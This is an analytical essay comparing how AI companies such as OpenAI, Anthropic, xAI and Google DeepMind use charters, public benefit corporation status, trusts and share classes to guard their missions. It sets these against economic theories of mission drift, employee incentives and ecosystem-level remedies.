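# Preserving the mission of AI companies: company structures compared with changes to finance and incentives

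## What a company's mission is and who can change it

A company's mission is the public purpose it states for itself beyond making a profit. Several of the companies that build the most advanced AI systems have similarly worded missions. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) quotes Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each professing to serve humanity. OpenAI and Anthropic also adopted unusual legal structures meant to hold them to that promise even when keeping it costs money. People who study these companies disagree about whether such structures are enough, or whether the finance and the market around the companies must change too. Lévesque, a law professor, doubts that the structures are enough, and concludes that when financial interests conflict with the mission, all three companies ultimately favour financial interests, whatever their structure.

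Anthropic is a large-scale example of the problem. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. In November 2026 it went public and, at the same time, sold more shares privately to seven technology companies. The two sales raised about $119.5 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the public part at $81.3 billion on the first day, more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June. Anthropic needed the money because about $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Its commitments total roughly $900 billion over a much longer period, nearly all of it for computing capacity and infrastructure.

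OpenAI also has investors, though it began in 2015 as a nonprofit that hoped to run on donations. The donations fell short. By July 2026 it was adding two bank chief executives to its boards and might list on the stock market in 2027, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026). The investors in both companies expect a return. When that expectation conflicts with the mission, company law largely determines who chooses between them.

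### Charters, boards and duties

Founders create a US corporation by filing a short document, called the certificate of incorporation or charter, with a state government, very often Delaware's. The charter contains the company's purpose and the kinds of shares it may issue, and it binds the people who run the company. Amending it in Delaware normally requires the board to propose the change and shareholders with a majority of the votes to approve it. So by default, changing a company's mission takes both the board and the shareholders.

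Founders can make a company's mission harder to change by requiring a larger majority to approve changes or by giving one holder a veto. In 2023, Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects part of the company's board and has no financial stake in the company. Anthropic expected most changes to the trust to need the trustees' agreement, but a large enough supermajority of shareholders could alter the trust without their consent.

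A company's "charter" usually means its certificate of incorporation, but the OpenAI Charter is a separate public statement of principles. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-minded project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most human work) before OpenAI does. In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the company adopt the principles. However, Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by critics who had opposed the company's original plans, points out that the promise isn't in the certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to bind the company legally.

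The board of directors hires and dismisses the chief executive and oversees the company. In an ordinary company, only the shareholders can elect, remove or sue the directors. Companies also often pay directors partly in shares. Anthropic concluded in a 2023 announcement that every important means of holding directors to account pushes them towards the shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic was arguing for its own alternative, but its description of ordinary companies is fair.

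The power to remove directors matters as well as the power to appoint them, because a director whom investors can dismiss has some reason to listen to them. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appoints all of the company's directors. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, Delaware's attorney general announced that only the nonprofit could remove them. The corporate filings are a better source on this point. Not For Private Gain found in them that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove directors, though shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

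Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty. They must inform themselves and think before they decide, and they must put the company's interests ahead of their own. Whom they serve depends on the type of organization. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) describes the Delaware norm for ordinary companies, which is that financial returns to shareholders should prevail when safety and profit conflict. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit form that both OpenAI and Anthropic use, must instead balance those returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. Directors of a charity owe their duty to its charitable purpose, and the state attorney general enforces it. The OpenAI Charter contains the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is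 to humanity", but an ordinary member of the public could not take a director to court over it.

Even shareholders seldom win such cases. Suppose a board holds back a finished AI model for three months of safety tests, a rival takes the customers, and a shareholder sues. Under the business judgment rule, US courts presume that directors acted properly if they informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal stake in the outcome. The shareholder has to overturn that presumption before the court will consider whether the delay was wise. Courts defer to directors because judges don't run companies and see a decision only after it has gone wrong, and because directors who expected a lawsuit after every loss would avoid taking risks.

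McDonnell and Rozenshtein note that the rule gives safety-minded managers significant leeway. It would also give much the same protection to a board that released the same model after a week of tests, honestly believing that speed served the company. The law thus leaves directors wide discretion. Within that discretion, who chose the directors and who can replace them matters more than how the charter words their duty.

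### Shares and votes

An ordinary share gives its owner a claim on the company's profits and a vote. A company can separate the two by issuing several classes of shares, each with its own voting and financial rights. Founders have long used this to sell most of a company while keeping control of it. For example, Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half of the votes at Meta but owns less than 15 percent of its shares.

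The practice has become common. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports the finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that 41 percent of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades. Large investors have opposed such arrangements for years, but since 1980 technology companies that used them have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while technology companies with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The difference may only mean that founders of very promising companies can get such terms.

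Share classes can protect a mission in the same way, if the votes go to somebody whose job is to guard it. The letters used to name the classes have no fixed meaning, which can mislead. Anthropic's Class N shares, which Amazon and Google hold, carry no vote on general matters. OpenAI's Class N is nearly the opposite. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy (2026) describes it as the share that lets the foundation control the board even if it sells its entire 26 percent stake.

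### Four companies in December 2026

The OpenAI entries below are based on OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Anthropic entries are based on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, and on Zinner for the number of board seats.

| Company | Stated mission | Legal form | Who elects the board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | To ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity | Public benefit corporation under the control of a nonprofit | The OpenAI Foundation appoints all directors |
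| Anthropic | Responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit | Public benefit corporation with shares on the stock market | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors; shareholders elect three, and the founders hold 50.1 percent of that vote |
| xAI | To understand the universe | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary for-profit corporation | SpaceX's shareholders; Elon Musk holds shares with extra votes |
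| Google DeepMind | To build AI responsibly to benefit humanity | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation | Alphabet's shareholders; its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares with ten votes each |

### Drift and honest changes of mind

Mission drift is a lasting shift in a company's decisions away from its stated mission, usually towards profit or growth. The definition concerns decisions because a company can depart from its mission without changing the wording. A single rushed product launch is a lapse that the company may correct, so it does not count as drift.

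A company can also keep its mission but change how it pursues it, which is how OpenAI describes its own history. It says it created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for larger research and wider deployment, and restructured in October 2025 to raise the capital and keep the talent that its mission requires. Not For Private Gain argues that the same restructuring raised commercial goals "from means to end". Its main evidence is that the nonprofit lost its right to govern AGI. OpenAI had earlier reserved that right for the nonprofit, and had taken investors' money in order to reach AGI. Under the new structure, the nonprofit has no such right beyond its say over safety and security and its power over the directors.

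The sequence of events fits both honest revision and drift, so the direction of the changes is better evidence. People who honestly revise their views about how to serve a mission should sometimes end up with the more expensive option. If one revision after another frees more money for growth, drift is the more likely explanation, even if someone argued sincerely for each step. It also helps to ask whether the reasons for a change would persuade someone with nothing to gain from it, and whether the company gave up anything it wanted to keep.

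Some arguments make it very hard for people inside a company to see that it has drifted from its mission. Anthropic holds that its safety research depends on building the most advanced models, that commercial success helps greatly to pay for those models, and that public benefit and profit therefore mostly call for the same decisions. This may well be right, but anyone who accepts it can present nearly any profitable decision as serving the mission, and would keep doing so even if the company had drifted.

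### Devices inside a company and changes around it

A firm-level mechanism is a device inside one company, such as its legal form, share classes or board rules, meant to protect its mission. One example is the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board. An ecosystem-level mechanism changes the conditions all companies operate under, such as how investors finance them, what they are liable for, and what rules bind their rivals. McDonnell and Rozenshtein discuss one example, a federal charter that every AI developer would need. A regulator could attach governance conditions to the charter, monitor the companies, and revoke the charter of any company that behaved unsafely.

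Founders can set up a mechanism inside their company with good lawyers and their investors' consent, whereas a federal charter needs an act of Congress. This largely explains why company-level mechanisms came first. Anthropic made a similar point in 2023, when it said that AI may do very large harm to people who never dealt with the company (economists call such harms externalities), and that the laws and social norms that restrain other industries with large externalities had not caught up with AI.

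Governments can also use incentives to strengthen company governance. McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest that regulators could inspect companies with stronger governance less often, or prefer them for public contracts. They also warn that regulators might trust an unproven structure and oversee the company too little.

### Three tests

Any device for protecting a mission, at either level, has to answer three questions.

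Anthropic expects no conflict between public benefit and commercial success in most day-to-day decisions, and designed its trust mainly for extreme events. Years of calm are therefore weak evidence that a structure meant to protect the mission will bind directors when following the mission loses money. Better evidence would be a decision that lost the company money and that the structure forced the directors to make. It also matters which decisions the structure covers. OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, but Not For Private Gain criticizes the requirement for not explicitly covering lobbying, where commercial interests may also conflict with the mission.

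A board's legal power over a company may not withstand pressure from those who supply its money and staff. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its undoubted legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then moved to hire Altman and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, and many of OpenAI's best researchers would probably have followed. Although no court had overruled the board, Altman was back within about a week, and most of the directors behind the dismissal eventually left.

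Protecting one company's mission may not help if its rivals have no similar protection. McDonnell and Rozenshtein argue that caution at OpenAI or Anthropic does no good against the gravest risks if Microsoft or Google rushes ahead, because a catastrophic system would threaten everyone, whichever company built it. They also expected ordinary for-profit companies to raise money more easily, so that a careful company would have to become more like them to keep up. The fundraising prediction has not held so far, since the company with the record stock market listing has a trust that elects most of its board, but that doesn't answer their point about rivals' conduct. Anthropic replies that a commercially successful and careful company can start a "race to the top", in which others adopt its standards. Those companies would have to choose to do so, because Anthropic's charter gives it no power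 over them.

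## Why companies drift away from their missions

A company can drift from its mission even if most of its owners would rather keep it. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) describes one way this can happen. The paper responds to Milton Friedman, who argued in 1970 that companies should make as much money as the law and ordinary ethics allow, and leave good works to individuals. Hart and Zingales agree with Friedman about charity, since shareholders can give a company's profits away themselves. They disagree when the same act produces both the profit and the harm. For a Walmart shareholder who worries about mass shootings, getting the company to stop selling high-capacity magazines may do more good than spending the dividends on gun control. Hart and Zingales argue that in such cases a company should do what its shareholders would vote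 for, even if that lowers the share price.

### Amoral drift

Suppose a share in an AI company is worth 100 if the company keeps a costly safety practice and 110 if it drops the practice. The practice prevents harm to outsiders equal to 20 a share. Shareholders care about that harm, but less than about their own money, so they value preventing it at three-quarters of its size, or 15 a share. They would vote to keep the practice, because a share is worth 115 to them with it and 110 without it.

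A bidder who cares only about money now offers 105 for every share. The bidder announces that, after buying more than half of them, they will drop the practice and force out the remaining holders at 104. A small shareholder faces these outcomes:

| | The bid succeeds | The bid fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sells | Gets 105 | Gets 105 and can buy the share back for 100 |
| Refuses | Gets 104 | Still has a share worth 100 |

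Selling is better for each holder in both columns. The practice ends if the bid succeeds and survives if it fails, but one small holder's choice almost never determines the outcome, so the 15 that the practice is worth to them doesn't affect their decision. Everyone therefore sells, and each holder ends up with 105 instead of something they valued at 115. The bidder makes 5 a share.

Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift". It can happen without a bid, because a board that expects one can protect itself by dropping the practice first. Each share is then already worth 110, so nobody can profit by paying more.

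No equally strong pressure works in the opposite direction. Anyone who wanted to buy the careless company and restore the practice would have to pay at least 110 for shares that would be worth 100 afterwards, and every well-meaning rich person would prefer that another one did it. Hart and Zingales also assume that people feel responsible for harm they cause but not for harm they fail to stop. If buyers did feel guilty about harm they failed to stop, some would step in, but only those who already owned a sizeable stake.

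The paper that presents the takeover story acknowledges that it is now mostly out of date in the United States. Delaware law makes it very hard for a bidder to pay shareholders who sell last much less than those who sell first. Many companies also have a "poison pill", a defence that makes a hostile purchase ruinously expensive, so a bidder has to win a shareholder vote first. Anthropic is further protected because someone who bought every share on the market still couldn't elect most of its board.

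Hart and Zingales think drift continues because directors and fund managers wrongly believe the law obliges them to maximize the share price. When they wrote, institutions held about 60 percent of publicly traded US shares, so fund managers' beliefs mattered a great deal. Their later paper, *The New Corporate Governance*, offers some evidence of pressure in the other direction. It describes a dramatic increase in shareholder engagement on environmental and social issues, sometimes in favour of actions that may reduce a company's market value.

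### Rewards for what a company can measure

Takeovers put pressure on the board, but people well below it make most of a company's decisions. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain how pay can unintentionally turn those people away from a mission. Their best-known example is the proposal to tie teachers' pay to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Even teachers who are neither lazy nor greedy could do this, because their time is limited and every hour spent on anything outside the test would mean giving up some of the bonus.

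A bonus can produce more work and less value. Suppose an engineer at an AI company divides the week between new features and safety testing. Neither is worth anything to the company without the other, so let the value of the week be the hours spent on features multiplied by the hours spent on testing. On a flat salary, the engineer willingly works 40 hours and splits them evenly, which gives 20 × 20 = 400. The company then adds a bonus for features, because it can count them. The engineer now works 50 hours but spends only 8 of them on testing, out of conscience, and the value falls to 42 × 8 = 336. An engineer who cared only about the bonus would do no testing, and the value would be zero.

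Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a general version of this. If an essential part of a job can't be measured, and time spent on it competes with time spent on the measurable part, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus. They assume people will do a fair amount of work without a bonus, which seems reasonable for researchers who joined a company because of its mission.

AI companies measure revenue closely and pay many of their staff partly in shares, whose value depends heavily on expected profit. But good safety work often prevents accidents, and nobody can count the ones that didn't happen.

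Strong rewards for profit would do little damage if safety work also raised profits, for instance because customers pay for reliability, or if, for someone doing both safety and commercial work, one made the other easier. Anthropic's argument that commercial success pays for safety research meets neither condition. The argument may be true of the company as a whole while each employee still gains more from an hour spent on the product.

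The theory also suggests remedies. A company can weaken the reward for profit. It can give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people and pay them differently, for example by keeping a safety team on fixed salaries. Where it can't use rewards, it can use rules, such as a ban on releasing a model before certain tests are complete. None of these remedies requires changing the company's charter, but someone in charge has to want them.

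### Nonprofit status as a commitment

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, apply similar reasoning to why anyone would start a nonprofit. The founder can't take the profits and can only spend them inside the organization, on things like better offices or shorter days, which are worth less to them than cash. Glaeser and Shleifer argue that this weaker reward is useful because other people can see it and trust the founder more.

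For example, suppose a founder has already collected the customers' money and could save 100 by quietly lowering quality. The bad conscience and lost reputation would be as bad for the founder as losing 60. In an ordinary company, the founder keeps the 100, so lowering quality is worthwhile. In a nonprofit, the same founder can only use the 100 for comforts worth perhaps 40 to them, so they leave the quality alone. Customers who understand this will pay a nonprofit more in advance, so even an entirely selfish founder may choose to start one. Glaeser and Shleifer point to child care, universities and nursing homes, where quality is hard to enforce in court. They cite evidence that for-profit nursing homes used more sedatives, a cheap way to keep patients calm.

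Nonprofit status as a commitment has limits that matter for AI. It works only if the founder can't convert the organization later and pocket the profits. Glaeser and Shleifer considered the commitment fairly credible because American law restricts what happens to the money when a nonprofit converts. The commitment also becomes less attractive as profits grow, because the founder gives up more, so they conclude that a very profitable organization is unlikely to be a nonprofit.

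The founder's financial incentive to adopt nonprofit status is also limited. Customers pay extra for a commitment that protects them, but an AI system may harm people who were never its customers, and nobody pays the founder extra to protect those people. Nonprofit status would still reduce the founder's gain from harming them, but only a founder who already cared about them would have a reason to adopt it.

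OpenAI's addition of a for-profit subsidiary partly fits Glaeser and Shleifer's model. However, founders in the model choose a for-profit form to enjoy the profits, whereas OpenAI says it added the subsidiary because it needed capital. The model also covers only the founder's reward. OpenAI's staff received shares in the subsidiary, so they had a strong financial incentive even though a nonprofit controlled it.

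### Staff and suppliers who own shares

The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) argues that the main danger comes from "superstakeholders", the shareholding employees and suppliers whom a company cannot do without. When the article appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic were both private companies without many small shareholders who might sell to a hostile bidder. Both had deliberately weakened their shareholders' influence over the board, but they had also given shares to indispensable employees and suppliers. Superstakeholders who dislike a decision can stop the company from working, whereas ordinary shareholders can only complain, sue or sell.

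Shares also change what staff and suppliers want. Someone on a salary, or a supplier waiting for payment, does best if the company is stable, because they gain little if a risk succeeds and could lose a lot if it fails. Shares give them a large part of the gain from success. Young companies pay in shares because they are short of cash and banks are reluctant to lend to them. Those shares can become very valuable. A sale of employees' shares in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

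Microsoft both invested in OpenAI and supplied its computing power. Sam Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* interprets the failed dismissal of Altman in November 2023 as employees and Microsoft overpowering a board that had no duty to make profits. The paper describes its account of their motives as speculative. Employees may have threatened to leave because of money, loyalty to Altman or a belief that the board was wrong, and one event can't show which. The argument about power is stronger than the argument about motive, since the staff and Microsoft could have forced the board to retreat whatever their motives were.

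The article concludes that organizing OpenAI as a PBC would probably not have helped. This makes sense because a PBC's special duties apply to its directors, but the pressure came from people who were not directors.

The article considers two remedies. The first is to link pay to safety, so that employees receive more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if accidents occur. Somebody has to measure safety, though, and a board that has drifted from the mission could adjust the measure, so the article suggests an outside referee similar to Anthropic's trust. Timing is a harder problem, because such awards usually pay out after about three years, while the worst effects of today's research might appear decades later. Few employees would accept pay delayed for that long.

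The second remedy is to borrow money on unusual terms and use it to pay staff and suppliers in cash. Under one proposed bond, the company would not have to repay the lenders if it met its social goals. Another would pay low interest but turn into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, which would reduce everyone else's stake. Both would make drift expensive for the people pressing for it. But it is hard to find enough lenders who care about the mission, especially for a private company that can't sell bonds to the general public. Anthropic's stock market listing lets it sell to the public, but also gives it the scattered shareholders described in Hart and Zingales's original theory.

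### Ries's "financial gravity"

Eric Ries, an entrepreneur known for the startup manual *The Lean Startup*, argues more broadly in *Incorruptible* (2026) that companies go bad mainly because of how people build them, and seldom because someone in charge is wicked. He calls the steady pull towards short-term profit "financial gravity", and says that people who design companies should allow for it, as bridge designers must allow for gravity.

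Founders tend to believe that their own good intentions will be enough to protect the mission. In *I wrote the playbook that built Big Tech*, a book excerpt, Ries (2026) describes a scientist starting an AI company to design medicines. Recruits feared that the same technology could produce weapons, and asked what would happen if investors replaced the scientist. The scientist planned to stay in control as chief executive. Ries had watched other founders rely on the same plan and lose their companies.

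Ries told Thought Economics that financial gravity follows three laws. First, it overrides the formal authority of those in charge. Second, it works through perception, so staff respond to what they think investors want, even if the investors want something else. Third, it grows with the difference in size, so one very large customer or investor can change how a company behaves without asking for anything. The second law resembles Hart and Zingales's point about mistaken beliefs, and the third resembles the argument about Microsoft.

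One of Ries's examples is FedMart, a discount chain that Sol Price founded in 1954. Price limited profit margins and paid about double the usual wage. By 1975 FedMart had forty stores and sales of more than $350 million a year. Its investors believed they could make more, so they removed Price and adopted conventional methods. By 1982 every store had closed. *Defying Financial Gravity*, Smus's review of the book, explains why such decisions can look sensible at the time. A company that cuts quality or wages saves money at once, but its reputation declines slowly, so its accounts look excellent for a few years before the damage appears.

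Other cases in the book are multitask problems. Smus recounts how the bank Wells Fargo set its staff a target of selling eight products to each customer, and employees opened about 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent.

A writer can find vivid cases for almost any theory of business, so the evidence beyond them matters more. Ries gave Thought Economics three figures:

- Companies controlled by a body that protects their purpose have a 60 percent chance of reaching their fiftieth year, against 10 percent for conventional companies.
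- In a survey of 401 chief financial officers, 78 percent would cancel profitable projects in order to meet stock analysts' targets.
- Only about 20 percent of founders who run venture-backed companies with standard governance are still chief executive three years after a stock market listing.

The survival figure is the most striking, but it may partly reflect which companies adopt such a structure. Grundfos, a Danish pump maker that Ries praises, was thirty years old when its founder transferred it to a foundation. A company that makes this change at thirty has already survived three decades, so the comparison overstates the benefit of foundations unless the researchers allowed for that. A company can also survive without staying loyal to its mission. The survey is good evidence that financial targets distort decisions, although the executives were sacrificing long-term profit, which an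 ordinary investor would also regret. The figure on founders shows that they often lose their jobs, but not that their companies then drifted or that the founders deserved to stay.

Ries also has an interest in the question because he has helped Anthropic and other companies with their governance. In a question session on the forum Hacker News, *I'm Eric Ries, author of "The Lean Startup" and new book "Incorruptible"* (2026), one reader of the book suspected heavy selection bias in its claim that such companies outperform. Another participant, who said they had worked at Anthropic, credited its unusual decisions to particular people and their close relationships, and couldn't think of any that had needed the trust. Ries replied that a structure is "like a shell", which protects what is inside it but can't make it healthy, and that Anthropic's chief executive could not have shown the same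 courage in a conventional company. This claim is more modest than the book's title implies, and it means that a company's mission still depends a good deal on people's character.

Smus raises the related objection that people should not be able to blame a company's structure for its actions when one founder holds 61 percent of the votes, as Smus reports for Meta. Founder control protects the company from investors, but makes the mission depend on the founder's virtue.

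### Whether a better charter would be enough

Google provides a rough test of these theories. Its founders kept voting control when it went public, so they faced no threat of a hostile takeover. If takeovers were the main cause of drift, Google should have been largely safe from it. Yet Smus, who reports seeing the change up close, agrees with a description of Google's culture as shifting from doing what was best for the user, to what was best for Google, to what was best for the person deciding. This is only an insider's impression, but it fits the theories about pay and targets better than the theory about takeovers.

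None of these theories gives much reason to expect that a statement of purpose in a charter will be enough to prevent drift. Hart and Zingales are sceptical of this approach because founders can't foresee every situation and courts rarely overrule directors. They have similar doubts about benefit corporations. They think filling the board with like-minded people works well for charities, but can keep incompetent managers in place in a business. They prefer to let shareholders vote on the broad outlines of policy.

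A company could write such votes into its rules, but they would protect the mission only if enough shareholders cared. In the takeover example, the typical shareholder would have to value the safety practice at more than its cost of 10 a share. Because funds hold most shares, fund managers would also have to ask savers what they want and vote accordingly. Hart and Zingales argue for that change, and for looser US rules on which proposals shareholders can put to a vote. Shareholder votes, their favourite firm-level mechanism, therefore depend on ecosystem-level changes.

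Glaeser and Shleifer's theory offers more support for charters. In it, a legal ban on taking profits changes a founder's behaviour for as long as the founder can't escape it. But it also predicts that founders will avoid such bans where profits are largest, so the leading AI companies may be especially likely to avoid them.

Ries is the most optimistic about what one company can do, and maintains that well-protected companies also earn better returns. If so, one might expect selfish investors to demand these structures and conventional companies to die out. In an interview with Thought Economics, Ries answered that the market doesn't select for creating value, because there are too many ways to make money by destroying it. That would explain why protected companies remain rare. It also weakens the case for relying on company structures alone, since the market would still reward less scrupulous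 rivals.

Employee pay presents the same difficulty. A company can reduce its employees' financial stake in growth, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory recommends, but other AI companies are competing for the same people. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that employees who doubt the warnings about AI can join a company that pays more and asks less of them, and that investors who share those doubts can fund that company. It concludes that citizens who believe AI poses serious threats should not leave the problem to private arrangements.

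## The public benefit corporation and its limits

Becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC) is the mildest legal change AI founders have made to protect a mission. Anthropic's founders chose the form in 2021, and OpenAI converted its for-profit company to a PBC in October 2025. In most respects a PBC is an ordinary Delaware corporation, with profits, shares and a board that shareholders elect unless the charter gives that power to someone else. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, first enacted in 2013, sets out the differences in eight short sections.

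### What directors must do

The company's certificate of incorporation must name at least one specific public benefit. This can be any good effect, or any reduction of a bad one, on people or interests other than the shareholders in their role as shareholders. The benefit need not be large or difficult to achieve. For example, Veeva Systems, which sells software to drug companies, promised to make its customers' industries more productive and to create good jobs (Veeva, 2021), both of which a growing software company would almost certainly do anyway.

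The board of a public benefit corporation balances shareholders' returns, the interests of the people the company affects, and the company's stated public benefit. The statute doesn't rank the three, so the board may give most of the weight to profit.

Supporters of the public benefit corporation expect it to work mainly through the board's decisions. *A Strong First Step* (2026) argues that boards that take the duty seriously will consider all the costs and benefits of a decision, not only its effect on profit. A director who asks about harm to outsiders is then doing the job the law describes. This is an advantage, but only at companies whose boards already take the duty seriously.

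If a shareholder challenges how directors balanced profit against other interests, the court applies a test much like the business judgment rule. An informed decision by directors with no conflict of interest stands unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. Owning shares doesn't by itself count as a conflict, so directors whose wealth depends on the share price may decide how much profit to give up.

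Directors who fail this test will still rarely have to pay damages. Delaware companies can exempt directors from damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyal ones or those made in bad faith. The statute treats a failure to balance interests as the kind of fault a company can excuse, unless the director had a conflict of interest or the certificate provides otherwise. Founders could therefore write a stricter rule into the certificate. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Dammann, 2024) found only weak commitments in some listed companies' certificates. Companies were more likely to add stronger commitments if their law firms had more experience with the form, so inexperience may explain some of the weakness.

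At least every two years, the board must send shareholders a statement on the company's public benefit. It must include the objectives the board set, the standards it chose for measuring progress, facts about the results, and the board's own assessment of them. The board doesn't have to publish the statement or bring in an outside reviewer unless the certificate of incorporation requires it.

Evidence from other states suggests that companies may neglect even to report. *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Solomon, 2021) cites a 2015 study of benefit corporations in those states, which found that only 8 percent of its sample had produced a report. The states had no explicit penalty for failing to do so. Greg Curtis, who runs the nonprofit shareholder of the clothing company Patagonia, itself a benefit corporation, told Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, that the form can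 become greenwashing because boards have so much leeway in running the business and in reporting on themselves.

### Who can sue

Members of the public can't enforce the balance, because the statute gives directors no duty to people who merely stand to gain from the public benefit. Only shareholders who own, alone or together, at least 2 percent of the company's shares can sue. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2 percent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

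To sue the directors of a company worth $1 trillion, plaintiffs must together own shares worth $20 billion before it lists, but only $2 million afterwards. *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (Chen and Mezzanotti, 2026) gives June 2026 valuations of $965 billion for Anthropic and $840 billion for OpenAI. At those values, a lawsuit against Anthropic's directors would have required $19.3 billion of shares before the company went public in November, and one against OpenAI's directors would still require $16.8 billion. Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation each own about a quarter of OpenAI and could sue alone, but few other holders could.

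Listing therefore allows ordinary people to sue for the first time. Two thousand shareholders with $1,000 each could together meet the threshold. They would need to buy their shares in advance, because someone who sues on a company's behalf must normally have owned shares when the board made the decision. The lower threshold also helps shareholders who think the board spends too much on safety, since they can equally claim that it has struck the wrong balance.

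Latsonas thinks that Delaware's attorney general could in principle sue as well. The statute's wording makes this doubtful for a PBC as such, since it bars anyone who holds too few shares from suing to enforce the balancing requirement. The attorney general has a firmer basis for acting on OpenAI, because a charity controls it.

No Delaware court appears to have enforced a public benefit against a board. Weiss (2026), citing a letter by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, reports in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that nobody is known to have tried. In August 2026, Latsonas wrote that the state's courts had not yet defined how directors must balance the public benefit against other interests. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI concerned its commitments as a nonprofit, not a public benefit corporation's duties. The lack of cases is poor evidence that boards have behaved well, since few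 shareholders would pay for a lawsuit they would almost certainly lose.

### How a company leaves the form

Delaware at first made it very hard for an existing company to become a public benefit corporation (PBC). The state required the approval of 90 percent of shares in 2013, two-thirds from 2015, and a majority from 2020 (Cooley PubCo, *Corporation converts to PBC*, 2021). The 2020 amendments also lowered the requirement for a PBC to become an ordinary corporation from two-thirds of its outstanding shares to a majority (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2020). According to Faegre Drinker's *New Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law*, the lower requirement also covers mergers that turn PBC shares into ordinary ones.

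Since 2020, holders of 60 percent of the votes have been able to drop the mission even if the other 40 percent object, whereas before then the 40 percent could have stopped them. Easier exit probably makes investors more willing to accept the form, but it also weakens the commitment. Fisch and Solomon, two law professors, ask what value the form still provides when shareholders can abandon it so freely, and whether a listed company can preserve the form's benefits at all.

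The usual obstacles to amending a charter still apply. The board normally has to propose the change, and the certificate can require a larger majority. A PBC is therefore much more secure if its board answers to a mission guardian than if investors choose its directors.

### A delayed model under two legal forms

Suppose an AI company has finished a model that would earn $2 billion in its first three months. Testers then find that it sometimes helps people plan attacks on power grids. The directors read the test results, have no conflict of interest, and must decide whether to spend three months fixing the problem. Their legal position depends partly on the reasons they record.

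| Decision and recorded reason | Ordinary corporation | PBC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay, because an attack would cost the company more than $2 billion in lawsuits and lost customers | Lawful | Lawful |
| Delay to protect outsiders, although shareholders will never recover the $2 billion | Open to challenge, because the directors admit that they are sacrificing shareholders' returns | Lawful |
| Release at once, because the revenue matters more than the danger | Lawful, if releasing the model breaks no other law | Probably lawful, although shareholders with enough shares could challenge the balance |

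Public benefit status makes a clear difference only when a delay permanently costs shareholders money, because directors can then give their real reason for it. In an ordinary corporation, a lawyer would advise them to say the delay protects the company's reputation, and that would usually be enough. Being able to give the real reason matters more when the victims cannot hurt the company's profits, because it is then hard to make a commercial case for protecting them.

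The PBC's directors may delay the model, but in practice nobody can make them do it. This freedom can even work against a mission. Goldblatt points out in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* that Delaware designed the form for profit-seeking companies that wanted to add a public purpose, and protected directors who departed from profit. OpenAI instead began with a mission and adopted the form to make room for profit, so the same rule now protects its directors when they depart from the mission.

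### Weiss's case that ordinary directors are already free

Weiss, a legal scholar at New York University, argues that the directors of an ordinary startup already have nearly all the freedom they need to put safety first. They can consider outsiders' interests as a means to long-term profit, and dangerous AI is plausibly bad for business. A young company may be especially cautious, since a scandal or lawsuit that Google could survive might ruin it.

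A shareholder who suspects that the directors cared about safety for its own sake must also overcome the business judgment rule by showing bad faith or a decision so irrational that it wasted the company's money. Directors can also ask new investors to promise not to sue over safety decisions. Courts enforce such promises only if they are narrow and reasonable, and the promises don't protect a director who deliberately breaches the duty of loyalty. Venture investors rarely sue founders anyway, because other founders would hear of it and seek funding from other investors.

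Weiss is equally unimpressed by the PBC as a way to restrain directors who neglect safety. Giving an outside body a veto over dangerous releases would do far more to restrain them than the PBC's duty to balance competing interests. An ordinary company can grant such a veto in its charter or by contract, and a recent Delaware law expressly allows contracts that require a company to get somebody's consent before it acts.

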